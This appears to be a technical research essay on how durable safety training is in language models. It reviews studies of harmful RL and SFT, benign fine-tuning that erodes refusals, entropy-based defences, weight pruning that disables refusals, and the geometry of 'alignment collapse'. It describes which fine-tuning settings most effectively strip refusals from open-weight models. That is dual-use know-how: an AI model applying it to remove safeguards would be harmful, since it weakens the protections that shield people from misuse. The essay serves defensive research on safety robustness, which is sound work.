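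Safety training is far too short to cause this sort of slow decline by its volume alone. If it makes models rigid, it more likely does so as in Liu and colleagues' experiment, by training a model repeatedly on a limited set of examples until it has almost memorised them. That may be rare in practice. Olmo 3, for example, had two epochs of SFT, as many as Liu and colleagues' moderately trained model.

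### Weight decay and the ease of instilling safety

Developers can influence plasticity during pre-training. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters at different strengths of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. Weight decay subtracts $\gamma\lambda\theta$ from the weights $\theta$ after the ordinary update in each training step, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay, usually 0.1.

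Stronger decay generally gave better results after fine-tuning, even in some cases where it made the base model worse. For a model with about 1 billion parameters and 140 training tokens per parameter, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the pre-training loss from 2.609 to 2.621 but improved reasoning after fine-tuning. With 20 tokens per parameter, the best $\lambda$ for reasoning was 1.0, ten times the default.

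One of the twelve tasks was safety. Han and colleagues used Bianchi and colleagues' recipe with 300 to 2,000 safety examples and scored the models' answers to 100 harmful prompts. They report that stronger weight decay in pre-training helped on this task too, so a more plastic model seems to learn more readily from safety training.

The plasticity that helps a model learn safety could also make its safety training easier to undo. Han and colleagues did not fine-tune the safety-trained models again, but they did measure how well models kept their general abilities while learning to reason. More plastic models sometimes lost more of these abilities, and refusals might be lost in the same way.

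### Would a rigid model keep its refusals?

The case for protection is simple. An attacker needs the model to change, and an over-trained model changes less in response to RL. Thirty-two epochs of refusals might then leave a model so sure of its refusals that later training could hardly shift them. (Heavy RL could conceivably entrench good behaviour in a similar way.)

One weakness in this argument is that it treats losing a behaviour like learning a new one. The plasticity studies test whether a model can still get better at maths, Vietnamese or reasoning. Removing refusals may require much less learning, because a safety-trained model usually still has the knowledge it declines to share. Progressive sensitivity even suggests that long training can make existing behaviour easier to damage.

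The argument also depends on how the attacker trains the model. Suppose that a model either refuses a harmful request, with probability $p$, or complies, and that training adjusts the log-odds of refusal, $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. RL that rewards compliance tries to raise $1 - p$. SFT on a compliant answer tries to lower the loss $-\log(1 - p)$. The strength of the push on $z$ is the slope in each case:

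$$\text{RL: } p(1 - p), \qquad \text{SFT: } p.$$

| Probability of refusal | Push from RL | Push from SFT | Chance that at least one of 8 sampled answers complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 99.6% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.90 | 57% |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 7.7% |
| 99.9% | 0.0010 | 0.999 | 0.8% |

As the model becomes more likely to refuse, RL almost stops pushing it toward compliance, because the model rarely writes a compliant answer for RL to reward. SFT pushes harder, because it supplies the compliant answer itself, and the error to correct grows as the model assigns that answer a lower probability.

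These slopes determine how long it takes to bring refusal down to 50%. The time is proportional to $2z + e^z - e^{-z}$ for RL and to $z + 1 - e^{-z}$ for SFT. A model that starts at 99.9% refusal takes about 76 times as long as one that starts at 90% under RL, but only about 2.6 times as long under SFT. These estimates come from a crude model with one adjustable parameter. AdamW would partly compensate for RL's small gradients by rescaling them, but RL still could not reward answers that the model never writes.

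So even on this optimistic picture, extra confidence protects strongly against harmful RL but only slightly against harmful SFT. The picture also leaves out shared weights. In a real network, SFT on one compliant answer changes the responses to many other requests, and heavier safety training could widen or narrow this effect.

### Lowering entropy on purpose

The closest evidence that rigidity can protect safety comes from Feng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Token Buncher*. They set out to make chat models nearly deterministic on harmful requests, so that harmful RL would have nothing to work with. They prove that, under some assumptions, the size of the RL gradient obeys

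$$\|\nabla J\| \le C\sqrt{H},$$

where $J$ is the RL objective, $H$ is the model's average entropy and $C$ is a constant. As entropy approaches zero, so does the gradient, whatever the reward.

This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, whose low-entropy model had larger gradients. But $C$ grows with how strongly the weights affect the model's output, and that effect may be much stronger in an over-trained model. The theorem also describes the average gradient over all possible answers, whereas training estimates it from a few samples. The estimate can be large in a step that happens to sample an unlikely answer and zero in the next.

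Feng and colleagues first tried simply training two Qwen2.5 models for low entropy on harmful requests. After harmful RL on the 7-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate on one set of test requests was 42%, compared with 79% for the undefended model. On another set it was 40.5%, only slightly below the undefended model's 45%. The low entropy had not carried over to all of the attacker's requests, and the exceptions were enough for RL to learn from.

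The full method uses RL to lower entropy across a wider range of answers. It also adds random noise to the probabilities of unlikely tokens, so an attack that raises those probabilities makes the model produce nonsense. In tests on three models, with four RL algorithms and two sets of requests, the ASR stayed below 2% in all 24 cases, while the undefended models reached 43% to 86%. Longer attacks made no difference, but harmful requests in an unfamiliar style, such as role-play, raised the ASR to about 14%.

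The defended model still learned a number puzzle with SFT and school maths with RL, improving in accuracy about as fast as the undefended model. It was rigid only on harmful requests, which is much more useful than the general loss of plasticity that Liu and colleagues found. However, Feng and colleagues produced this rigidity deliberately, and the added noise also contributed. The undefended models had been through their developers' ordinary safety training, and harmful RL overcame it quickly, so such training does not seem to create enough rigidity on its own.

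Harmful SFT remained a separate problem. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it can still bring back harmful answers, though this also weakens some of the model's abilities. They suggest combining their method with other defences.

### Harmful SFT and the missing experiment

No study appears to have tested harmful fine-tuning on models known to have lost plasticity, though some of the experiments described earlier come close. Huang and colleagues' 50-epoch run fitted its safety examples almost perfectly, much as Liu and colleagues' 32-epoch run fitted its maths data, yet the model resisted harmful SFT only slightly. However, Huang and colleagues did not measure the model's plasticity or compare the model with one trained for fewer epochs.

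Ji and colleagues' film-review test offers a hint about RL. Extra positive training sped up the reversal even with PPO, the opposite of what we would expect if the training had made the models rigid. The models may not have trained long enough to become rigid, and because a film review can continue in many ways, RL would have had plenty of variety to work with.

Even defences built to resist harmful SFT mostly just delay its effect. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six of them to four chat models and continued the same attack for three epochs. The model was more harmful at the end of all 72 runs than at the start, though one defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout. According to *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025), earlier defences are weak because harmful examples still provide a usable gradient. Over-training on refusals would leave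 that gradient in place too.

Methods that make a model slow to train also have a theoretical limit. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe one that alters the structure of the weights, and prove that it works against someone who is not trying to get round it. They also prove that, for a broad class of such methods, an attacker who knows enough can restore fast training by making the model somewhat larger. Liu and colleagues' repair raises a similar doubt about rigidity from over-training, since it restored plasticity using only the base model and some sample answers.

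A direct test would copy Liu and colleagues' design with refusals in place of maths. One model would train on a set of safety examples for 2 epochs and another for 32, and both would then undergo the same harmful SFT and the same harmful RL. The test would also need to measure general ability afterwards. Hossain and colleagues found that when they looked only for the most harmful result, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's score on a broad knowledge test from 59% to 18%. A rigid model might lose general ability in this way before it became usefully harmful, and ASR alone would not reveal that loss.

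The test should also include a harmless new task, to check the trainability condition in Rosati and colleagues' earlier definition of resistance. A model too rigid to learn that task would be a poor starting point for the developer, who might need to correct its over-refusals or teach it about a new kind of misuse.

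## A theory of why safety sits on a steep slope

Benign fine-tuning regularly weakens refusals, sometimes after only 100 examples. This is surprising because a model's weights can move in billions of independent directions, and refusals seem to depend strongly on only a few of them. An update made for an unrelated purpose, such as teaching school maths, should almost always miss those few.

Max Springer and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that benign fine-tuning can start in a harmless direction and then bend towards a harmful one, after which the damage grows with the fourth power of training time. (Max Springer is not the Springer of the OLMo experiments.) The idea is plausible, but the proof has a gap and the experiments do not test the fourth-power law. The theory also leaves open whether heavier safety training makes the slope steeper.

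### Why a random update should be harmless

Let $\theta^*$ be the weights after safety training and $\Delta\theta$ the change that fine-tuning makes to them. The safety loss $\Delta u$ is the fall in the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal answers on safety prompts. If the model already matches the ideal answers perfectly, this fall equals the KL divergence between the model before and after fine-tuning. For a small change,

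$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta,$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information, a matrix that records how strongly the model's outputs change when its weights move in each direction. The formula has no slope term because the divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed. It is the earlier formula for forgetting with $F$ in place of the Hessian. Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, reach the same expression and use it to map the updates that keep safety loss below a limit. These form an ellipsoid, which is narrow in the sensitive directions and wide in the others.

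The eigenvalues of $F$ give the sharpness in each direction. For a move of 0.1, the quadratic term is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 100 \times 0.01 = 0.5$ in a direction with sharpness 100 and 0.00005 in a direction with sharpness 0.01.

Suppose a model has $n$ weights and only $d$ sensitive directions. On average, a random update puts a share $d/n$ of its squared length into those directions. With 7 billion weights and 10 sensitive directions, that share is about one part in 700 million, so the safety loss should be negligible.

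Max Springer and colleagues prove a version of this result but reject it as a description of real fine-tuning. The task determines real updates, so they are not random, and $F$ changes as the weights move. The distance the weights move is also, by itself, a poor guide to damage. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* reports that models whose weights have moved about equally far can differ widely in how well they keep their general abilities.

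### The alignment instability condition

The theory applies when three things hold at once, which the paper calls the alignment instability condition. Let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, and let $P$ be the projection onto the sensitive directions.

1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** Nearly all of the sensitivity in $F$ lies in $d$ directions, each with a sharpness of at least $\lambda$.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** At the start of fine-tuning, the gradient almost entirely misses those directions, so $\|Pg\| \le \varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$.
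3. **Curvature coupling.** The gradient turns towards those directions as training proceeds, so $\|F^{1/2}P\,\nabla g\,g\| \ge \gamma$ for some positive $\gamma$.

The training path has velocity $-g$ and acceleration $\nabla g\,g$, which measures how the gradient changes as the weights move along it. The factor $F^{1/2}$ gives more weight to acceleration in sharper directions.

Coupling isn't needed if the gradient points partly into the sensitive directions from the start. The weights then move into those directions in proportion to the time $t$, and safety loss grows as $t^2$. Harmful fine-tuning probably works this way. When *RefusalGuard* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10 harmful examples, interference between the updates and the directions involved in refusal rose sharply.

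### How the fourth power arises

Max Springer and colleagues treat training as gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Over a short time $t$, the weights move by

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,\nabla g\,g + O(t^3).$$

Under initial orthogonality, the $t$ term contributes almost nothing in the sensitive directions, which leaves the $t^2$ term. The drift theorem accordingly says that movement into those directions, weighted by sharpness, is at least

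$$\tfrac{\gamma}{2}t^2 - \varepsilon t - O(t^3).$$

According to the cost theorem, safety loss is at least half the square of this weighted movement, minus an error that grows with the cube of the total distance moved. The weighted movement grows as $t^2$, so its square grows as $t^4$, and the leading term of the bound is $\gamma^2 t^4/8$.

A model with only two weights shows the mechanism. Let safety loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda y^2$, so that only $y$ matters for safety, and let the fine-tuning loss be $-ax + cxy$. Starting from $x = y = 0$, fine-tuning at first changes only $x$. But once $x$ has grown, the slope in the $y$ direction is $cx$ and no longer zero, so training begins to move $y$ as well. After a short time,

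$$x \approx at, \qquad y \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}act^2, \qquad \text{safety loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{8}\lambda a^2c^2t^4.$$

The table sets $a = c = 1$. In the last row, fine-tuning pushes $y$ directly at a speed of 0.1 from the start.

| | $t = 0.1$ | $t = 0.2$ | $t = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal start, sharpness 100 | 0.00125 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Orthogonal start, sharpness 200 | 0.0025 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
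| Direct overlap, sharpness 100 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

With an orthogonal start, doubling the training time multiplies the safety loss by 16, while doubling the sharpness only doubles it. Doubling the coupling $c$ multiplies it by 4. (The paper writes its bound as $\lambda\gamma^2t^4$, which counts sharpness twice, because $\gamma$ already includes it. The proof gives $\gamma^2t^4$.)

Fourth-power growth is slow at first and then steep, which would fit a model that seems unharmed for a while and then abruptly stops refusing. The paper cites earlier work that reported this pattern. It also cites models that lost much of their safety within five updates, but direct overlap is a simpler explanation for such an early loss.

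### A valley that bends with the path

The proof does not fully establish the law. The error in the cost theorem can grow as $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small (0.001 versus 0.0001 at $t = 0.1$). The guaranteed minimum could therefore be below zero at the short times for which the paper states the law.

In the two-weight model, suppose safety depends on $y + \frac{c}{2a}x^2$ instead of $y$ alone. At the start, the sensitive direction, the sharpness and the coupling are the same as before, so the three conditions still hold. But the valley of safe weights now bends with the training path, so $y$ and $\frac{c}{2a}x^2$ cancel along the path and the $t^4$ term disappears.

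An appendix to the paper partly addresses this by letting the sensitive directions turn during training. The result then also requires the coupling to outweigh the turning. One would still normally expect fourth-power growth after an exactly orthogonal start, but the three conditions alone do not guarantee it.

Training will also rarely start exactly orthogonal. Any initial overlap dominates until roughly $t = 2\varepsilon/\gamma$, so fourth-power growth could appear only between then and the point where the approximation breaks down. The theory does not give the number of training steps in this window or establish that the window exists for a given model.

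The paper calls degradation under its conditions "structurally inevitable". In a reworded abstract from June 2026, Turbal, Metevier and colleagues still say the conditions guarantee degradation, but say only that fixed protection of the sensitive directions "can fail". The weaker wording fits the argument better, because a defence that removed the sensitive component from every update would also cancel the drift in the theorem, and would fail only if the sensitive directions changed.

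### A perfect model and very small steps

The quadratic formula assumes that the model already gives ideal answers, with ideal probabilities, to every safety prompt. No real model does, and any slope that remains in the safety loss adds a term that outweighs every term in the theory for small moves. A second appendix makes a weaker assumption, but it also rules out any remaining slope.

The theory also makes the simplifying assumption that training follows gradient flow. Developers usually fine-tune with AdamW or a similar method, whose rescaled steps can point into the sensitive directions even when the raw gradient does not. Large learning rates, which are common in short fine-tuning runs, also move the weights beyond the range where the expansion is accurate.

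### Seven datasets and an overlap score

Max Springer and colleagues tested for low-rank sensitivity using 100 safe answers from BeaverTails. For each block of weights, they computed the gradient on every answer, compressed it to 4,096 numbers by random projection, and built a Fisher matrix from the compressed gradients. The eigenvalues fell steeply in every type of block.

Some of that fall was unavoidable, since a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues. The test also didn't compare safety data with other data. Guo and colleagues did, and found that the most sensitive directions accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity on safety data and 27% on science questions. Sensitivity is therefore fairly concentrated in both cases, but more so for safety.

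The main experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. Gemini 2.5 Flash then graded the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Llama, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
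| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| School maths, 100 random examples | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 examples selected to damage safety | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Explicitly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

For each run, the researchers computed an overlap score by putting the actual change in weights into the quadratic formula. After full fine-tuning, the bad advice and the explicitly harmful data had clearly higher scores than the ordinary data. The selected Alpaca examples were an exception, because they raised harmfulness to about 3.7 in both models but had an overlap score close to that of ordinary data. With LoRA, the score was not clearly related to harmfulness. The researchers suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions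 to the weights, which would make a Fisher matrix computed beforehand less reliable.

These results give some support to the quadratic formula but don't specifically support the fourth power. The team graded each model only before and after fine-tuning, so the results don't show how damage changed over time. They did not measure the initial orthogonality, and they found that calculating the coupling required too much computation. A high overlap score at the end of training could mean that the path curved into the sensitive directions or that it pointed there from the start.

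A direct test would record the log-probability of refusals at many points during benign fine-tuning. On a log-log plot, a slope near 4 would favour the theory and a slope near 2 would favour direct overlap. The attack success rate would be too coarse to distinguish the two.

### Does safety have directions of its own?

The best-known evidence that safety depends on a small part of a model comes from Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They scored every weight in Llama-2-7B-Chat by its importance for refusing harmful requests and, separately, for following ordinary instructions. They then zeroed weights that mattered for the first but not the second. Zeroing less than 3% of the model's weights raised the attack success rate (ASR) from zero to over 90%, while average accuracy on six standard tests stayed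 above 50%, compared with 58% originally.

Removing a few directions from each weight matrix had a similar result. One such edit raised the attack success rate to 71% on plain requests and 97% on requests with an adversarial suffix, and left accuracy at 58%.

This supports the idea that sensitivity is concentrated, with three qualifications. Three per cent of 7 billion weights is still about 200 million. Setting weights to zero is also a much larger disturbance than the small weight changes in the theory. Finally, the weights that mattered most for safety also mattered for other abilities. When Wei and colleagues removed the top safety weights without sparing the ones needed for ordinary instructions, accuracy fell to about 35%.

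*Safety at One Shot* (2026) looked at gradients instead of individual weights. It found that different refusal examples push a model's weights in nearly the same few directions, so a single general example can approximate the gradient from a whole batch.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (titled *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* at NeurIPS), dispute that any such directions belong to safety alone. They compared the base and post-trained versions of five Llama and Qwen models and took the directions in which the weights differed most as a candidate "safety subspace". They repeated the tests with base models they had trained on safe BeaverTails answers.

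They then fine-tuned the models on maths problems or on harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay in the candidate subspace. Both kinds of training were more effective in this subspace than in random directions. The subspace seems to contain directions in which any training has a large effect.

Next they mixed the two kinds of data, with 20% harmful examples, to see whether they could filter out the harm and keep the maths. Removing the candidate directions reduced harmfulness and maths accuracy together, though the pattern varied between models. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, keeping a quarter of the directions gave a maths accuracy of 53% for the candidate subspace and 50% for random directions, with almost equal harmfulness (1.65 and 1.64). In the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 75% in both cases, but harmfulness was 1.56 for the candidate subspace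 and 1.40 for random directions. That gap may be noise, but it is consistent with the candidate directions mattering more for harm.

The updates from safety training also overlapped more with those from maths than with those from harmful data. This is unexpected if safety has its own region of weight space, since safety training and harmful fine-tuning should then both act on that region.

Ponkshe and colleagues' findings are consistent with low-rank sensitivity. Ponkshe and colleagues defined their subspace by where post-training had moved the weights. The theory is about the directions in which a small move would change refusals the most, and these can be different directions. Under the theory, a sensitive direction can also matter for other abilities.

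Their findings are a bigger problem for initial orthogonality. If safety shares its most important directions with general learning, ordinary fine-tuning will often move the model along them from the first step. Benign data would then damage safety through direct overlap, even if the path never bends. Wei and colleagues' finding that the top safety weights are also vital for general ability suggests such an overlap too.

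Another test by Wei and colleagues suggests that the sensitive directions can change during training. They froze the most safety-critical weights and fine-tuned the rest on Alpaca. With 10 examples, freezing 48% of the weights cut the ASR from 53% to 34%. With 100 examples, the ASR was 94% either way. They suspect that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. The result could also mean that the sensitive directions turned during fine-tuning, or that safety was never confined to the frozen weights.

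### What follows for the amount of safety training

The bound depends on sharpness, coupling and fine-tuning time. It has no term for the amount of safety training, and Max Springer and colleagues do not derive how more examples or epochs would change sharpness or coupling. The theory could help explain the rebound that Ji and colleagues found if heavier training raised either one, but it would predict more durable behaviour if heavier training lowered both.

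Safety training could reduce sharpness. In the earlier toy model, which refuses with probability $p$ and otherwise complies, the Fisher information with respect to the log-odds of refusal is $p(1-p)$, which shrinks as $p$ approaches 1. A more confident model is therefore flatter by this measure, and Guo and colleagues measured a large flattening after safety training. But flatness at one point does not determine how far away the steep part begins. If a model refuses 99% of the time, its refusal rate still falls to 50% when later training lowers the log-odds of refusal by 4.6.

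Under the fourth-power law, even a large change in sharpness would have a limited effect on how long safety lasts. The time to reach a given safety loss is proportional to $\lambda^{-1/4}$, so doubling the sharpness shortens it by 16%, and a tenfold increase shortens it by 44%. With direct overlap, the time is proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, and the same increases shorten it by 29% and 68%.

The theory's quadratic formula may describe a heavily trained model better than a lightly trained one, because the heavily trained model is probably closer to its optimum. That would make the formula unreliable for comparing the two.

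Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a rival theory that does connect reversal to the model's current state. They split the effect of fine-tuning into a push from the new data and a "rebound force" that depends on how safe the model already is and how narrow its range of answers is. In their simplest case, the force is

$$-p\sum_i q_i^2 + (1-p)\sum_j r_j^2,$$

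where $p$ is the probability of a safe answer, and $q_i$ and $r_j$ are the probabilities of each next token within safe and unsafe answers. If every refusal opens with the same token, the first sum is 1. If refusals open in ten equally likely ways, it is 0.1, and the pull away from safety is ten times weaker. Their experiments with safety data of varying diversity were consistent with this prediction.

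The theory does not imply that more safety training always speeds up reversal, because the force is multiplied by $p(1-p)$. When safe and unsafe answers each have only one possible opening, the rebound part of the change is fastest at a refusal rate of about 79% and only a tenth as fast at 99%. If the theory is right, training on thousands of identical refusals would be riskier than training on the same number of varied ones.

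## 256 or 10,000 refusals: a direct comparison of dose

Theories of sharpness and rebound leave open whether training a model on more refusals makes its refusal behaviour last longer. Guo and colleagues trained two chat models on 0, 256 or about 10,000 extra safety examples, then fine-tuned every version on harmless data.

The versions with 256 extra examples usually ended up less safe than both those with 10,000 and those with none. The versions with 10,000 were often safer than those with none. However, several of these differences are small enough to be noise, and ordinary full fine-tuning made every version answer more than half of the harmful requests.

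### Two doses with the same starting score

Both models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had already been through their developers' safety training. For the larger dose, Guo and colleagues took harmful prompts from a public safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, and had GPT-4o write explicit refusals. They do not clearly state the source of the 256 examples, so the two sets may differ in content as well as size. Each dose was trained for five epochs, which works out to about 65 weight updates for the small dose and 2,500 for the large one.

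The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that a model answers. Here the requests came from HEx-PHI, the set of harmful instructions from Qi and colleagues' study, and GPT-4o mini judged the responses. As released, Llama answered 6.2% of the requests and Qwen 7.3%. After either dose of extra training, both models answered none.

Researchers therefore cannot determine from a test on the finished model whether it was trained on 256 refusals or 10,000. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) found a similar plateau when it varied the share of safety examples in fine-tuning from 0% to 60%. Jailbreaks became much less successful once the mix included some safety examples, but raising the share above 5% brought only modest further improvement.

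### The small dose did worst

Guo and colleagues then ran full fine-tuning for five epochs on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca or Dolly, which updates the weights only 25 times. They also ran a longer test on 5,000 Alpaca examples. The table gives the ASR before and after fine-tuning.

| Model and later fine-tuning | No extra refusals | 256 | About 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before | 6.2% | 0% | 0% |
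| Llama, 100 Alpaca examples | 75.4% | 85.7% | 59.6% |
| Llama, 100 Dolly examples | 66.9% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Llama, 5,000 Alpaca examples | 71.2% | 74.8% | 67.6% |
| Qwen, before | 7.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen, 100 Alpaca examples | 63.6% | 72.4% | 67.5% |
| Qwen, 100 Dolly examples | 73.6% | 79.6% | 67.8% |
| Qwen, 5,000 Alpaca examples | 57.9% | 69.4% | 57.6% |

The small dose (256 refusals) did worst in all six comparisons. After 100 Alpaca examples, Qwen with the large dose (10,000 refusals) still did worse than Qwen with no extra training. After 5,000 examples, the two were nearly level.

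Each figure is an average over only two random seeds. In the worst case Fraser and colleagues found, identical runs differed by nine points. If Guo and colleagues' runs were that noisy, differences below about eight points could easily be chance. The 26-point gap between the two doses for Llama on Alpaca is well above that, and so is the large dose's 16-point advantage over no dose. The large dose's disadvantage for Qwen on Alpaca is four points, and the gaps for Llama on Dolly are all under seven.

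The six comparisons are also not independent. The three for each model probably started from the same safety-trained versions, so one unlucky run of the small dose could have affected all three. If dose made no difference, the small dose would still come out worst in both models 1 time in 9.

The choice of harmless examples also matters. Guo and colleagues used two published methods to rank Alpaca examples by how much their gradients conflicted with safety, and fine-tuned Llama on the 100 that conflicted least. With one method, the three versions scored almost the same, at 52.7%, 54.2% and 54.5%. With the other, the small dose did best (61.8%), followed by the released model (66.7%) and the large dose (70.6%). A repeat with random examples gave 76.2%, 83.0% and 63.4%, close to the original figures. The large dose's advantage in Llama is therefore fairly reliable for random Alpaca examples,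 but it does not extend to every harmless dataset.

Whether the large dose made the models more brittle also depends on the measure. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, models given the large dose had a lower ASR than those with no extra training in three of the four comparisons. But their ASR also rose more in three of the four, because the released models already answered 6% or 7% of the requests before fine-tuning. On Dolly, for example, Llama's ASR rose by 64.5 points with the large dose and 60.7 points without it, but its final ASR was still slightly lower with the large dose.

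### Fine-tuning strong enough to damage the model

The fine-tuning damaged general performance as well as refusals. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores about 25%, the released Llama fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 Alpaca examples and to 28.0% after 5,000. The 5,000-example results for Llama therefore come from models that could barely do the test.

The large dose itself cut Llama's MMLU score from 68.6% to 63.1%, before any benign fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, that version was the safest of the three but had the lowest MMLU score, 47.2%. Some of its apparent safety could come from answers too poor to count as harmful. Hossain and colleagues guard against this by discarding attacks that cut a related knowledge score by more than a tenth. A similar rule for MMLU would exclude all three Llama runs on 100 Alpaca examples but none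 of the three Qwen runs.

Guo and colleagues also used a learning rate of 0.00005, 100 examples and batches of 20, which are close to the most damaging settings found in earlier work. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025), harmfulness levelled off at learning rates above 0.00005 and peaked with 50 to 100 examples and with batches of 10 to 20. That study selected its examples to damage safety, so the peaks may be different for random examples. Even so, such damaging settings make a difference between doses harder to detect.

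Guo and colleagues tried two gentler methods for the benign fine-tuning, LoRA and ASAM (a variant of SAM, which favours flat minima). They left the earlier safety training unchanged.

| Later fine-tuning on Alpaca | Llama: none | Llama: 256 | Llama: 10,000 | Qwen: none | Qwen: 256 | Qwen: 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 24.5% | 11.0% | 4.5% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 58.8% | 31.2% | 9.1% | 21.2% | 16.7% |
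| ASAM, 100 examples | 63.3% | 77.6% | 42.1% | 32.7% | 18.7% | 24.5% |
| ASAM, 5,000 examples | 68.5% | 67.3% | 49.4% | 60.3% | 52.1% | 34.2% |

After LoRA on 100 examples, the released Llama became slightly safer, going from 6.2% to 2.4%, while both versions with extra refusals got worse. After 5,000 examples, the version with 10,000 refusals was the safest of the three. For Qwen, the version with 256 refusals did best after 100 examples with both methods. Overall, 10,000 refusals beat 256 in six of these eight comparisons. This is the most consistent finding in the study, but the reason could be the content of the two datasets rather than their size.

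Safety training with DPO instead of SFT did not prevent the collapse. The DPO-trained Llama went from 0% ASR to 67.0% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and to 67.9% after 5,000. Guo and colleagues tested only one DPO dose, so this result cannot show whether more DPO would have helped.

Fine-tuning on 100 benign examples also removed most of what the large dose had added to Llama's scores on two other safety tests, where higher scores are safer. Its WildChat score fell from 64.2 to 27.0, compared with 16.0 for the released model, and its StrongREJECT score fell from 90.5 to 47.0, compared with 44.8. Neither test included a fine-tuned copy of the released model, so the results do not show whether the large dose left Llama safer after fine-tuning than it would otherwise have been.

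### How a few refusals could do harm

Guo and colleagues do not explain why 256 refusals might be worse than none. Perhaps a short training run on a narrow set of refusals partly replaces the developer's broader safety training with a simpler behaviour that is easier to lose. A run on 10,000 prompts covers many more kinds of request, so the new behaviour might be broad enough to make up for the loss of the original training.

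*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) offers some evidence that newly added safety is fragile. It trained models to be safe using probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. LoRA fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations then removed the safety of all four trained versions. One version's harmfulness score rose from 0.09 to 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the original Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed at 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. When at least 20% of the conversations were harmful, every model ended between 0.66 and 0.87. The models differed in the kind of safety training as well as the amount, so the comparison is weak evidence about dose.

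Llama 3.1's existing safety training also makes Guo and colleagues' doses hard to interpret. Meta's original safety data may have been far larger than either dose. If it contained 90,000 examples, the number of safety examples in Olmo 3's SFT data, the three versions of Llama would have been trained on 90,000, 90,256 and 100,000 safety examples in total. The experiment therefore compares different amounts of data added after the original safety training, which may have different effects from enlarging the original dataset.

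### Flatter refusals and sharper directions

Guo and colleagues measured sharpness to find out why refusals fail. For each weight matrix, they took 100 harmful prompts $x_i$ with refusals $y_i$, computed the gradient $g_i$ of the log-probability of each refusal, and averaged the products:

$$\hat F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,g_i^\top, \qquad g_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

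This is the empirical Fisher information, and its largest eigenvalue gives the sharpness in the most sensitive direction. Extra safety training lowered that sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised it by a factor of 11.2 in one matrix of the last layer, while sharpness kept falling in the middle layers. In a parallel test with science questions, sharpness in the last layer rose by a factor of only about 1.2.

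The flattening and Max Springer and colleagues' description of safety as concentrated in a few sharp directions can both be right. Springer and colleagues measured how sensitivity is distributed among directions in a safety-trained model, whereas Guo and colleagues measured how the largest value changed during training. Suppose three directions have sharpness 100, 1 and 1 before safety training and 1, 0.01 and 0.01 after it. The model has become a hundred times flatter, but the same share of its sensitivity lies in one direction. Guo and colleagues also found high concentration, with an estimated 8 important directions for refusals and 11 for science questions. Springer and colleagues did not compare models before and after safety training, so their measurements cannot show that such training makes a model sharper.

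The hundredfold flattening also sounds more impressive than it may be. The true Fisher information, which appears in Max Springer and colleagues' theory, averages over all the answers a model might give. The empirical version uses only the supplied refusals. In the earlier toy model with refusal probability $p$, the two quantities with respect to the log-odds of refusal are

$$F_{\text{true}} = p(1-p), \qquad F_{\text{empirical}} = (1-p)^2.$$

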